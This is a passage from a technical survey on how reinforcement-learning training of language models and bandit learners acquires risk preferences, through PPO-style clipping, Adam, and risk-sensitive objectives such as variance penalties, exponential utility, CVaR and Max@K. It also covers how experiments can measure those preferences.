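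Their explanation involves a second kind of clipping, which GRPO inherits from PPO. It limits how far the policy can move, rather than the size of the reward, when a program makes several updates from one batch of answers. For each piece of text, the program computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. With a typical limit of 0.2, a positive advantage has no further effect once the ratio exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage has none once the ratio falls below 0.8.

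On the first update from a batch, all the ratios are 1, so this clipping does nothing and random rewards have an average effect of zero. In later updates, if a ratio has risen above 1.2 by chance, only negative advantages still count, so the average update lowers the probability. If a ratio has fallen below 0.8, only positive advantages count, so the average update raises the probability.

These pushes affect common and rare text differently. Text with an original probability of 0.9 would need a probability above 1.08 to get the downward push, which is impossible, so it can only get the upward push, when its probability falls below 0.72. Text with an original probability of 0.02 gets the downward push as soon as its probability exceeds 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing computer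 code, which is associated with higher accuracy in this model, and random rewards made it do so more often. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

Later work supports part of this account. *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also finds that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more concentrated, but that this is not enough to improve accuracy. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems, and found that the models could often complete a test question from its opening words. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped but random ones did not. Clipping can therefore explain why random rewards change a model's behaviour, but whether the change raises its score depends on what the model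 had already learned.

The effect seems smaller when rewards carry real information. El Mansouri and colleagues found that ratio clipping stabilised training with a faulty checker but did not make up for the checker's errors. Gao and colleagues simulated learners that made up to eight passes over each batch. Clipping shifted their final policies by at most 0.074, while policies reached with different baselines were 0.50 to 1.10 apart on the same scale.

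### Adaptive optimisers

Most language-model training uses an optimiser such as Adam to turn gradients into parameter updates. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves the parameter by $\eta m/\sqrt v$. Dividing by $\sqrt v$, which measures the size of recent gradients, could also penalise large rewards. The results below are calculated from this formula for the two-action learner, not measured in experiments.

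How strongly Adam distorts preferences depends on how many recent gradients its averages cover. If they covered only the latest gradient, every step would be the same size and only the gradient's sign would matter. With $p=0.5$ and no baseline, the risky action that gives +3 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise would then raise the gap in 20 per cent of rounds and lower it by the same amount in 30 per cent, so the learner would move toward the safe action.

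Adam's usual settings mostly avoid this distortion. The average of squared gradients typically covers about the last 1,000 updates, so one large reward barely changes the divisor. In the same example, the distortion shortens the average step toward the risky action by less than 1 per cent. Some programs average over only about 20 updates, which shortens the step by roughly a sixth but leaves its direction correct. Much rarer and larger rewards would cause more distortion, while combining many answers into each update reduces it.

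Adam has a greater effect on the second-order drift. As the policy concentrates, Adam's divisor shrinks with the gradient, so the logit steps stay about the same size. In the safe-or-risky problem, the drift in the risky action's probability becomes about $+0.144\eta^2$ at $p=0.1$ and $-0.144\eta^2$ at $p=0.9$. When both actions start equally likely, the risky action is then ahead in about half of runs, instead of two thirds under REINFORCE with an exact baseline. The calculation assumes that the learner tries the risky action many times within Adam's averaging window, so it fails once that action is very rare.

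Adam also cancels any constant factor in the gradient, so multiplying all the rewards by ten makes almost no difference unless the update contains another term, such as regularisation, that stays the same size. Removing GRPO's division therefore matters mainly because it changes the relative weight of different groups, and much less because it changes the overall size of the advantages.

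## Objectives that build in a risk preference

The risk preferences described so far were side effects of noise, clipping or uneven sampling. A designer can also choose a risk preference deliberately by replacing the mean reward with an objective that depends on the whole distribution of rewards. For example, a driving program might be designed to make slower trips to avoid rare crashes, while for a language model, one correct solution in many attempts might be enough.

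Suppose the risky action gives a normally distributed reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the safe action always gives 0.7. A learner that maximises mean reward chooses the risky action. Three common objectives can change this choice. In their formulas, $G$ is the reward the learner receives under its policy.

The mean-variance objective is $\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[G]$, where $\lambda$ sets the price of variance. Exponential utility gives

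$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right],$$

which is risk-averse for negative $\beta$, risk-seeking for positive $\beta$, and close to the mean when $\beta$ is near zero. For normal rewards it equals the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth.

| Objective | Risky action | Safe action |
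|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.7 |
| Mean minus 0.3 times variance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta=-0.6$ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average of the worst tenth | −0.755 | 0.7 |
| Average of the worst five-sixths | 0.70 | 0.7 |

A learner that maximises the average of the worst tenth would choose the safe action even if it paid −0.7.

The variance penalty and exponential utility agree here because the rewards are normal. They differ for a free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The ticket has mean 1 and variance 9, so its value under the variance penalty is −1.7, below a guaranteed reward of 0, even though the ticket can never lose. Its value under exponential utility is about 0.18. The average of its worst 10% of outcomes is 0, the same as having no ticket.

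The units of reward matter too. Multiplying every reward in the original pair by ten multiplies the variance by 100. The risky action then scores −20 and the safe one 7 under both the variance penalty and exponential utility, and the designer has to divide $\lambda$ and $\beta$ by ten to restore the tie. The average of the worst tenth grows tenfold, like the mean.

### Why the variance gradient needs two samples

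Write $g$ for the bracket in the REINFORCE rule, the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The gradient of the mean reward is $\mathbb{E}[Gg]$, which one sample estimates without bias. The variance is $\mathbb{E}[G^2]-(\mathbb{E}[G])^2$, and its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[G^2g]-2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\mathbb{E}[Gg].$$

The last term is a product of two averages. Estimating both from the same reward $r$ gives $r^2g-2r\cdot rg=-r^2g$, which on average is the negative gradient of the mean squared reward. A learner that used this estimate to lower its variance would raise its mean squared reward. In the example, the mean squared reward is 2 for the risky action and 0.49 for the safe one, so the learner would move toward the risky action.

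The learner can solve the problem by using a separate, independent sample to estimate each average. With a batch, it can estimate the mean reward from one half and the gradient from the other, though this halves the data behind each estimate. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests this method.

The learner can instead keep a running estimate $y$ of its mean reward and train on the modified reward $r-\lambda(r-y)^2$. The average step is correct if $y$ is correct, but an outdated estimate biases it. With $\lambda=0.3$ and $y=0$, the modified reward averages 0.4 for the risky action and 0.55 for the safe one, although the two actions should tie.

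### Variance that comes from randomising

A learner's reward varies because the actions are noisy, but also because the learner chooses among them at random. For two actions, the total variance is

$$p\sigma_R^2+(1-p)\sigma_S^2+p(1-p)(\mu_R-\mu_S)^2.$$

The last term is the spread of mean rewards. With $\lambda=0.3$, the objective for the pair above is $0.7-0.027p(1-p)$. This equals 0.7 if the learner always chooses the same action, and slightly less for any mixture. The learner therefore moves toward whichever action is already more likely.

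A larger penalty can push a learner toward the worse action even without noise. Suppose one action always gives 1, the other always gives 0, and $\lambda=2$. The objective is $p-2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of the better action, and it falls as $p$ rises from 0 to 1/4. A learner that starts below 1/4 becomes steadily more likely to choose the worse action, because occasionally choosing the better one makes the learner's rewards less predictable.

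Penalising only each action's own variance avoids this. The objective is then the policy's average of $\mu_a-\lambda\sigma_a^2$, so the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem with a different reward. Turinici (2026), in *Softmax gradient policy for variance minimization and risk-averse multi armed bandits*, estimates this new reward by drawing the chosen action's original reward twice. Half the squared difference between the two draws equals $\sigma_a^2$ on average. If the learner chose an action separately for each draw, the same calculation would estimate the total variance, including the part that comes from randomising over actions.

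Turinici's basic rule is designed to find the action whose reward varies least, regardless of mean reward. If rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same reward variance, it converges to that action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. A more general version, which trades off mean reward against variance, has the same guarantee.

In 1,000 simulated runs with two actions whose standard deviations were 1 and 2, the learner was almost always choosing the less variable action within 200 rounds. A harder test used ten actions with variances drawn at random between 1 and 5. After 2,000 rounds, the learner chose the least variable action just over 70 per cent of the time, and many of its mistakes were minor because the two lowest variances were often nearly equal. The simulations did not compare the learner with any other method.

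This setting is unusually safe from lock-in because learners abandon the best action when its estimates are noisy, and here the best action has the least noisy estimates. If rewards are normal, the variance estimate has a standard deviation of 1.4 for the steadier action in the two-action test and 5.7 for the other. The main drawback is the second draw, which requires repeating the same action in the same situation. This is possible in a simulator but not in most real tasks.

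### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues replace the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between two independent outcomes:

$$D=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|G_1-G_2|.$$

The risky action's Gini deviation $D$ is about 0.56, so a penalty of 0.53 per unit of deviation makes the two actions equal. They remain equal if the units of reward change, because $D$ scales with the reward. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, and the smaller is their average minus that amount. The mean minus $D$ is therefore the expected value of the worse of two attempts, and the mean plus $D$ is the expected value of the better one.

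A learner that reduces the Gini deviation $D$ penalises each outcome by its average distance from other outcomes, whereas a variance penalty uses the average squared distance. An outcome 10 away from all the others counts 10 under the Gini deviation and 100 under the variance. Luo and colleagues estimate these penalties by sorting the total rewards of a batch of episodes (single attempts at the task).

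Luo and colleagues first compare the methods in a maze where each step gives a reward of −1. One square on the shorter route instead gives −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so its mean is also −1. A slightly longer route avoids that square and has no variance. When the reward for reaching the goal was 20, the split-batch variance method learned the longer route well. When it was 40, that method and two others that penalise the variance of the total reward did worse, even though a fixed bonus does not change the variance of a route that always reaches the goal. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the squared rewards in the gradient. The policy's randomness may also contribute, because an agent that reaches the goal in only some episodes early in training has a more variable total when the goal's reward is larger.

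A fourth method penalises the variance of the rewards at individual steps by replacing each reward $r$ with $r-\lambda r^2+2\lambda ry$, where $y$ is the current mean reward per step. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $y=-1$, a goal reward of 20 becomes −24, while the reward for an ordinary step becomes −0.9, so the learner has a strong reason to avoid the goal. This method found the safe route when the goal reward was 20 but failed when it was 40.

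In a simulated moon landing, touching down on the right side added noise with a standard deviation of 90 to the reward. None of the four variance methods learned to land reliably. The Gini learner earned about as much reward as ordinary REINFORCE and landed on the left more often. On three simulated robots with noisy regions, the Gini learner earned more and visited those regions less than the other methods based on total reward, but the method based on per-step reward also learned to avoid them.

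The maze gives good evidence that variance penalties are fragile, because only the goal reward changed and each method had ten runs. But the tests favour the Gini deviation, since Luo and colleagues chose reward changes that expose the weakness of squared rewards. Their method also needs many episodes for each update, and it still penalises randomising. When two actions give certain rewards of 0 and 1, the Gini deviation is $p(1-p)$, which equals the variance, so the trap described above remains.

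### Exponential utility

The gradient of exponential utility has the ordinary policy-gradient form, with the advantage

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta G}]}-1\right).$$

The denominator is the same positive number for every action, so it changes the length of the average step but not its direction. REINFORCE with the transformed reward $e^{\beta r}/\beta$ therefore needs only one sample. The objective also adds no extra penalty for randomising, so if two actions are each worth 0.7 under it, every mixture of them is also worth 0.7.

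The exponential objective is harder to use in longer tasks because rewards received before an action scale the term that depends on later rewards, so dropping them changes the gradient. In ordinary REINFORCE, the learner can ignore these earlier rewards because they only add a term that averages to zero.

*Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient* (Liu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless weights each action by the exponential of the rewards that follow it. The paper tests this on CartPole, where a learner earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, for up to 200 steps. Over ten runs, a learner with $\beta=-0.1$ improved faster and earned more than ordinary REINFORCE.

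This result is weak evidence about the effect of noisy rewards, because CartPole's rewards are not random. With negative $\beta$, the weight $e^{\beta r}/\beta$ is always negative, so every update makes the sampled actions less likely, just as a baseline set too high would. Ordinary REINFORCE without a baseline makes them more likely, because all the rewards are positive. At $\beta=-0.1$ and the discount factor in the test, the first action of an episode that fails after 20 steps also has about 930 times the weight of the first action of a full-length episode. The learner therefore learns mostly from its failures, and this may explain the faster progress even if aversion to risk plays no part.

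Such extreme ratios also cause numerical problems. At $\beta=-1$, the weight for a full episode would be about $10^{-38}$. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) addresses this with a critic that stores the logarithm of the expected exponential, and it rescales and clips the critic's gradients. On CartPole, this critic led to optimal policies for all four values of $\beta$ tested between −1 and 1, while a critic that stored the exponential itself did so for only one.

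They then test three simulated robots that can earn equal rewards by moving left or right. One side has a region that adds zero-mean noise, with a standard deviation of 7 or 10, to the reward. Over ten runs per task, their learner mostly avoided the noisy region. It outperformed an earlier exponential actor-critic on every task. On two tasks it matched a method that penalises the variance of individual rewards, and on the third it outperformed that method. Avoiding the noise did not lower the mean reward, so these tests show that the learner had a risk preference but not how strong it was.

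In a small grid where a learner must walk past a cliff, moderately negative values of $\beta$ made it take a detour, while positive values made it walk along the edge. At $\beta=-10$, the estimated values became so large that the learner never reached its destination. The learner in this test stored the exponentials directly, but Granados and Pacheco warn that even their stabilised version may fail on some tasks.

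### The average of the worst outcomes

To maximise CVaR for the worst fraction $\alpha$, the learner first estimates the cutoff $q$ below which that fraction of its rewards falls. The gradient is then

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min(r-q,\,0)\,g\right].$$

Every reward above the cutoff has a weight of zero, so with $\alpha=0.1$, nine out of ten samples only help to locate the cutoff. In 43 per cent of batches of eight, no reward falls in the worst tenth. For normally distributed rewards, estimating the average of the worst tenth as precisely as the mean takes about 3.7 times as many samples, and for the worst hundredth it takes about 21 times as many.

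Discarding successes can stop learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the learner is right 60 per cent of the time. The worst tenth of its outcomes are all zeros, and this remains true until accuracy passes 90 per cent. Until then the gradient is zero, so the learner has no signal to follow. A designer can start with a large $\alpha$ and lower it during training, but the learner then has a weaker risk preference for much of that time.

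CVaR also penalises randomising between actions. The risky action and a guaranteed reward of −0.755 have the same worst-tenth average, but choosing between them with equal probability lowers that average to about −0.83. The worst tenth of the mixture contains the worst twentieth or so of the risky outcomes, and guaranteed rewards of −0.755 make up the rest.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

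Risk-seeking objectives are useful when a user can try several times and keep the best result. Developers often report a language model's pass@1, its accuracy on a single attempt, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Ordinary training usually raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k, because the model concentrates on a few ways of answering.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train on exponential utility with positive $\beta$, calculated separately for each prompt. They replace the average in the advantage formula with the average over a group of answers. With 16 answers and right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages are:

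| Correct answers out of 16 | Ordinary: correct, wrong | $\beta=2$: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94, −0.06 | +2.14, −0.14 |
| 8 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.38, −0.38 |
| 15 | +0.06, −0.94 | +0.03, −0.43 |

For any single prompt, the objective still rises with accuracy, but the relative weight of prompts changes. At $\beta=2$, a small gain in accuracy on a nearly impossible problem counts up to 7.4 times as much as the same gain on a nearly solved one.

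A risk-seeking objective can favour variety without lowering average accuracy. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of problem, and method A solves one kind while method B solves the other. The model is right half the time whether it always uses A or picks a method at random. With two attempts per problem, always using A still solves half the problems, but picking at random each time solves three quarters. Exponential utility with $\beta=2$ is 0.50 for the policy that always uses A and 0.72 for the random one.

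Jiang and colleagues also use a bandit with 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The learner starts concentrated near an action worth 0.6, and the best action is worth 1. Learners with $\beta$ below 4 stayed at 0.6 throughout the test, while those with higher values found the best action. For a learner earning 0.6, the best action has an advantage of 0.4 under the ordinary objective and 0.99 at $\beta=4$. Very large values of $\beta$ slowed learning again, as their theory predicts.

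On language models, they compare this objective with GRPO. The results below are average percentages over six sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | GRPO: pass@1, pass@32 | Exponential: pass@1, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4, 37.5 | 21.3, 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6, 45.3 | 28.6, 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7, 48.1 | 30.3, 53.1 |

The gains at 32 attempts appear in all the models tested, which is fairly strong evidence, although the results do not show how much they vary between repeated training runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8 per cent of the problems that the GRPO model never solved became occasionally solvable, while 3 per cent moved the other way. The model also became somewhat less reliable on easy problems, where 3 per cent went from always solved to mostly solved and only 1 per cent improved. Two other models still did worse than their untrained versions when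 given very many attempts.

Max@K maximises the expected best reward among $K$ attempts, which is what matters to a user who keeps only the best one. For $K=2$ this equals the mean plus the Gini deviation, so the best of two attempts at the risky action has an expected reward of about 1.56. The gradient weights each attempt by the average amount by which it beats the best of the other $K-1$, counting zero when it does not.

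That weight is never negative. Using it directly therefore encourages the same committal behaviour as a low baseline. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline that makes the advantages in each group sum to zero while leaving the average step unchanged. Each answer's advantage becomes the average best score of the sets of $K$ answers that include it, minus the average best score of the sets that leave it out. For four answers and $K=2$:

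| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Minus the group mean | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Max@2 without the baseline | 0 | +0.67 | +2 | +4 |
| Max@2 with the baseline | −1.33 | −1.33 | 0 | +2.67 |

Even B becomes more likely without the baseline. Adding the baseline gives A and B the same advantage, because neither is the best answer in any pair except the pair of A and B.

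In training with $K=2$, the baseline raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 5.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with the version without it. GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts. The 77.4 per cent reduction in gradient variance reported earlier is less direct evidence, because Takashiro and colleagues estimated it from Adam's running averages. Jiang and colleagues independently found that the version without the baseline did badly, with a pass@1 of 16.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 21.4 per cent for GRPO. They too attribute this to the lack of negative advantages.

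Max@K has a clearer purpose than exponential utility, but it stops providing a learning signal at a lower success rate. If a group contains fewer than $K$ wrong answers, every set of $K$ includes a correct one and all the advantages are zero. With $K=2$, for example, the model learns nothing from a prompt where it got seven of eight answers right. Exponential utility still gives that prompt a small weight, which Jiang and colleagues credit for their method's better single-attempt accuracy.

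In both sets of experiments, the checker gives each answer a fixed reward, so training can exploit only the variance between answers. If the same answer could receive different scores, both objectives would also reward that variation. At $\beta=2$, normally distributed scoring noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.09 to an answer's value. This bonus is justified if the outcome itself varies and the user can try again, as with a program that sometimes finds a better solution. If only the grader varies, the user gains nothing. As with group normalisation, noise can reverse the order of two kinds of answer only if scores take more than two values. Takashiro and colleagues leave noisy rewards to later work.

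### Answers with uncertain scores

A reward model can also be wrong about an answer in the same way every time, and a developer normally uses only one reward model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for the same answer differed noticeably.

This is uncertainty about a score. The answer has one true quality, which the developer doesn't know but better measurement would reveal. Even someone indifferent to risk should be cautious about this uncertainty, because training selects for high scores and therefore for overestimates. If 100 answers are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score is too high by about 2.5 on average. By contrast, when the reward itself varies from one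 try to the next, a user who cares only about the average can ignore the variance.

The regularisation term keeps a model close to its starting point, the reference model, by penalising the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current probability $\pi$ and its reference probability $\pi_0$. Banerjee and colleagues multiply this penalty by $\sigma^2$, the estimated variance of the answer's score. They describe the resulting policy as favouring answers with a high ratio of score to variance, and give its probabilities as proportional to $\pi_0e^{\hat R/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, where $\hat R$ is the score and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty.

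That formula cannot be quite right, since adding the same constant to every score would change the policy it gives but does not change which policy is best. Solving the problem exactly gives

$$\pi=\pi_0\exp\left(\frac{\hat R-\nu}{\beta\sigma^2}-1\right),$$

where $\nu$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. The method does more than hold uncertain answers near their reference probabilities. Suppose two answers have equal scores and equal reference probabilities, but score variances of 1 and 0.1. The ordinary penalty leaves both at 0.5, while the new one lowers the more uncertain answer to about 0.21.

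For each of seven combinations of language model and scorer, the experiments trained 80 models with the new penalty and 80 with the ordinary one. For GPT-2, the reward was the average score of the ten reward models, the uncertainty was their disagreement, and a larger reward model's score stood in for true quality. Compared with the ordinary penalty, the new one reduced the variance of true quality across the 80 trained models from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share that ended up worse than the reference model from 29 to 5 per cent. Average quality did not differ significantly. In the other six combinations, where a language model gave each answer a range of plausible scores, the variance fell by a factor of 2.5 to 9.

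These results show that the method makes training more predictable, but not that it does so by identifying unreliable scores. Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ also changes the strength of the penalty. On a scale from 1 to 100, a range 20 points wide has a variance of about 33, so the new penalty is about 33 times as strong as the ordinary one. Any penalty that strong would keep the trained models close to the reference model and therefore to each other. When Banerjee and colleagues shrank the scale to 1–10, the benefit fell from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to smaller differences in uncertainty between answers, but a weaker overall penalty would have the same effect. Training a third group with a uniform penalty of the same average strength would distinguish between the two explanations.

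## Measuring a learner's risk preference

When a risk preference arises from reward noise and the learning rate, no parameter specifies it, so an experimenter has to infer it from the learner's choices. Those choices also depend on the starting policy, the baseline and the length of training, so a good experiment has to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of the noise.

### Moving the noise from one action to the other

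Take two actions, left and right, that both have a mean reward of 0. The learner starts with equal probabilities and uses a baseline of exactly 0. The experimenter then trains separate groups of learners that differ only in where the noise is. For ordinary REINFORCE, the diffusion calculation above predicts these long-run results:

| Condition | Left reward | Right reward | Runs ending on left |
|---|---|---|---|
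| Left noisy | ±1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Right noisy | 0 | ±1 | 1/3 |
| Noise shared by both | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | 1/2 |
| No noise | 0 | 0 | Policy never moves |

In the shared condition, one coin toss per round sets the reward for both actions. The reward's variance is 0.5, half that of the noisy action in the first two conditions, so the mean squared step from equal probabilities is the same in all three. If learners favour left in the shared condition, the cause cannot be a difference in noise between the actions. If the probabilities change at all in the noiseless condition, the program or the baseline is wrong.

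Swapping the noisy action's position separates a preference for noise from a preference for one position, which can arise, for example, when a program breaks ties in favour of the first action. Suppose 60 per cent of runs end on left when left is noisy, and 46 per cent when right is noisy. Half the difference, 7 points, is the effect of noise. The two shares average 53 per cent, so the bias toward left is 3 points.

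### How many runs

A run here means a complete training from a fresh start with its own random draws. Suppose the true share of runs ending on the noisy action is 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from 50 per cent, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the experimenter needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 780$$

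runs. These can be 390 with the noise on the left and 390 with it on the right. The number rises quickly as the effect shrinks:

| True share ending on noisy action | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 67% | 70 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |

These figures apply when the share is compared with exactly one half. If it is compared instead with the share measured in a control group, which has its own sampling error, telling 55 per cent from 50 takes about 1,560 runs in each group.

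Haupt and Narayanan used 100 runs per simulation and drew 90 per cent confidence bands. For a proportion near one half, such a band extends about 8 percentage points either way. That many runs were enough to detect the effect in epsilon-greedy, which almost abandons the noisy action, but would be too few to detect most of the effects expected from a softmax learner with small steps.

### Finding the risk premium

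The share of runs that favour each action shows the direction of a preference, but not how large a difference in mean reward would offset it. To measure that difference, the experimenter raises the safe action's reward in small steps, resetting the baseline and training a new group of learners at each value. The risk premium is the difference in means at which half the runs favour each action.

Suppose $\eta=0.1$, the noisy action's rewards are normal with variance 1, and training lasts 100 rounds. By the diffusion approximation, the noisy action is ahead in about 53 per cent of runs when the two actions have equal mean rewards. Each increase of 0.01 in the safe action's reward lowers that share by about 3 points, so each action is ahead in half the runs when the safe reward is about 0.012 above the noisy action's mean. Measuring this premium to within 0.006 either way takes about 3,500 runs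 with the safe reward set near that level.

After a million rounds, the noisy action is ahead in two thirds of runs when the means are equal, but a difference in means of roughly 0.001 is enough to offset this preference. Longer runs make the preference easier to see but also easier to overcome, because the effect of a small difference in means has longer to accumulate. In the limit, the premium needed to offset the preference falls to zero, since the better action eventually wins at any constant learning rate. Reports of the premium should therefore include the run length.

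Haupt and Narayanan use the opposite convention. They call a learner risk-neutral if, when the actions have equal mean rewards, it chooses them equally often as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Under that definition, a REINFORCE learner with an exact baseline is risk-seeking, although it would not give up any mean reward in the limit.

### A historical model

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, used this method on agents with a built-in risk preference. Their learning rule moves an estimate $v$ toward each new result $x$ by

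$$2\alpha\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-v)}}\,(x-v).$$

At $\beta=0$ the fraction is one half and the rule is an ordinary moving average. When $\beta$ is negative, results below the estimate count more than results above it, so the estimate settles below the mean. For normal rewards with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average update is provably zero only at $\mu+\beta\sigma^2/2$. In simulations, the rule settled accurately at this value on normal data. On evenly spread data it missed the value, although its estimates still rose with $\beta$.

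Five agents, with $\beta$ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, trained on a long series of two-armed bandits. One arm gave a fixed reward and the other, the risky arm, gave a normally distributed reward with variance 0.5. At the start of each 20-round episode, the program drew the fixed reward and the risky arm's mean from a standard normal distribution and assigned the arms to random positions. Each agent had a recurrent network that could remember earlier choices and rewards, which let it learn about new arms within an episode. Training across episodes to produce an agent that learns within each one is called meta-training.

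Delétang and colleagues then tested each agent on a grid of fixed payments and risky means, recording how often it chose the fixed arm in round 20 over 30 random seeds per point. A risk-neutral agent with full knowledge would switch arms along the diagonal where the fixed payment equals the risky mean. The risk premium is the vertical distance between that diagonal and the region where the agent chose each arm about half the time. For an agent that knows the risky mean, the formula predicts a premium of 0.25 at $\beta=-1$, zero at $\beta=0$ and −0.25 at $\beta=1$.

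The region mostly moved in the predicted direction as $\beta$ rose. Two results were unexpected. Agents with negative $\beta$ made mixed choices over a large area that seemed to depend only on the risky arm's mean. Delétang and colleagues had no clear explanation but suggested that these agents treat their environment as an adversary, against which random choices can be useful. The nominally risk-neutral agent was also slightly risk-averse, which they attributed to random exploration during training.

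An agent that only maximises reward could still show the same aversion within an episode because of the hot stove effect, in which an agent that leaves the risky arm after bad draws learns nothing more about it. Showing the agent both arms' rewards in every round would remove this effect, and any remaining premium would reflect how the agent values risk.

The evidence for a shift across the five settings is stronger than the evidence about any single agent. With 30 seeds, a 50 per cent share has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, though results at neighbouring grid points provide supporting evidence. Each value of $\beta$ also had only one trained agent, so the slight risk aversion at $\beta = 0$ could be due to chance in that one training run.

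These agents learn the value of each action and choose the action with the highest value. The experiment therefore shows how to measure a premium, but it isn't evidence about the premium of a policy-gradient learner. Measuring that would require repeating the training with different random seeds, because the preference would arise during training.

### Recent tests

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) contains the closest recent test of risk preference in policy-gradient agents. Its agents cross a maze like the one Luo and colleagues used, in which one square gives a random reward with the same mean as the others. Each agent's objective penalises a different measure of variability, and the agent collects 50 episodes before each update. Penalties based on the Gini deviation and three other measures worked fairly reliably across four tests. Variance penalties produced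 much noisier gradients, so an agent trained with one may keep crossing the random square because it has failed to learn, even though its objective is risk-averse. The maze holds the means equal, as a good test should, but it has no adjustable safe reward, so it can't be used to measure a risk premium.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) uses a bandit with random means and standard deviations, but trains with a form of Q-learning rather than a policy gradient. The risk-averse version earned an average total of 12.96, about 0.4 per cent less than the risk-neutral version's 13.01, and the spread of its totals was about 3 per cent smaller, at 2.34 compared with 2.41. Once a learner in this problem has found the best arm, it can reduce the remaining noise only by dividing its choices among several arms, so an experimenter who recorded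 only the arm it chose most often would miss its risk preference.

Behaviour in longer tasks can be harder still to interpret. In *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained agents cross a grid with obstacles, and the noise is switched off during the test to reveal their planned routes. The most risk-averse agents head straight into an obstacle and accept a loss of 35, which an observer might mistake for recklessness. But avoiding obstacles for the full 35 steps would usually lose the same amount, and sometimes more with bad luck. Agents with intermediate settings still take the risky corridor, then wait a couple of moves before collecting the reward. Neither route shows how much reward an agent would give up to avoid noise, whereas a choice between two rewards measures this directly.

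### What can mislead

**Stopping early** can hide a preference. In the example above, the noisy action leads in 53 per cent of runs after 100 rounds but eventually in two thirds, so the shorter experiment needs about 30 times as many runs to detect the preference. Experimenters can control for this by choosing several run lengths in advance and reporting the results for all of them. The lengths should be spaced by factors of ten because the policy changes more and more slowly. Stopping when the result looks interesting would also raise the rate of false positives.

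If some runs end with a high probability of choosing an action and others with a low one, the average can describe a policy that no learner has. A histogram of the final probabilities shows this split, with separate counts for runs above 0.9, below 0.1 and in between.

**An inaccurate baseline** changes the learner's policy even when rewards are certain, and one that is too low makes the learner commit to whichever action it tries first. In a bandit, the experimenter knows the mean reward the actions share and can use it as the baseline. If the method under test has to learn its baseline, the noiseless condition should learn it the same way. The experimenter can then repeat the test with the baseline raised and lowered by equal amounts.

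A learner's response to skewed rewards can look like a preference about variance. The earlier reward, which is 3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 otherwise, has the same mean and variance as its mirror image, which reverses the signs. Second-order stochastic dominance is a stricter ordering that compares how far each reward falls short of a threshold on average. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) explains that one reward dominates another if its average shortfall is no larger at any threshold. The average shortfalls of the original reward and its mirror image are 0 and 0.2, respectively, for a threshold of −1, and 1.2 and 1.0 for a threshold of +1, so neither dominates. A learner that prefers one of them is responding to skew. The control is to use symmetric rewards first, then run each skewed reward and its mirror image.

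Unequal starting probabilities change both the drift and which action the learner eventually settles on. In a bandit, setting the logits equal solves this problem. A neural network may start with a slight preference, so the experimenter should record it before training and randomize which action gets the noise. Starting half the runs at a probability of 0.1 and half at 0.9 does not solve the problem, because the drifts at those two points do not cancel.

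**Entropy bonuses** reward a policy for spreading its choices, and many programs add them to encourage exploration. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the average change in the logit gap is

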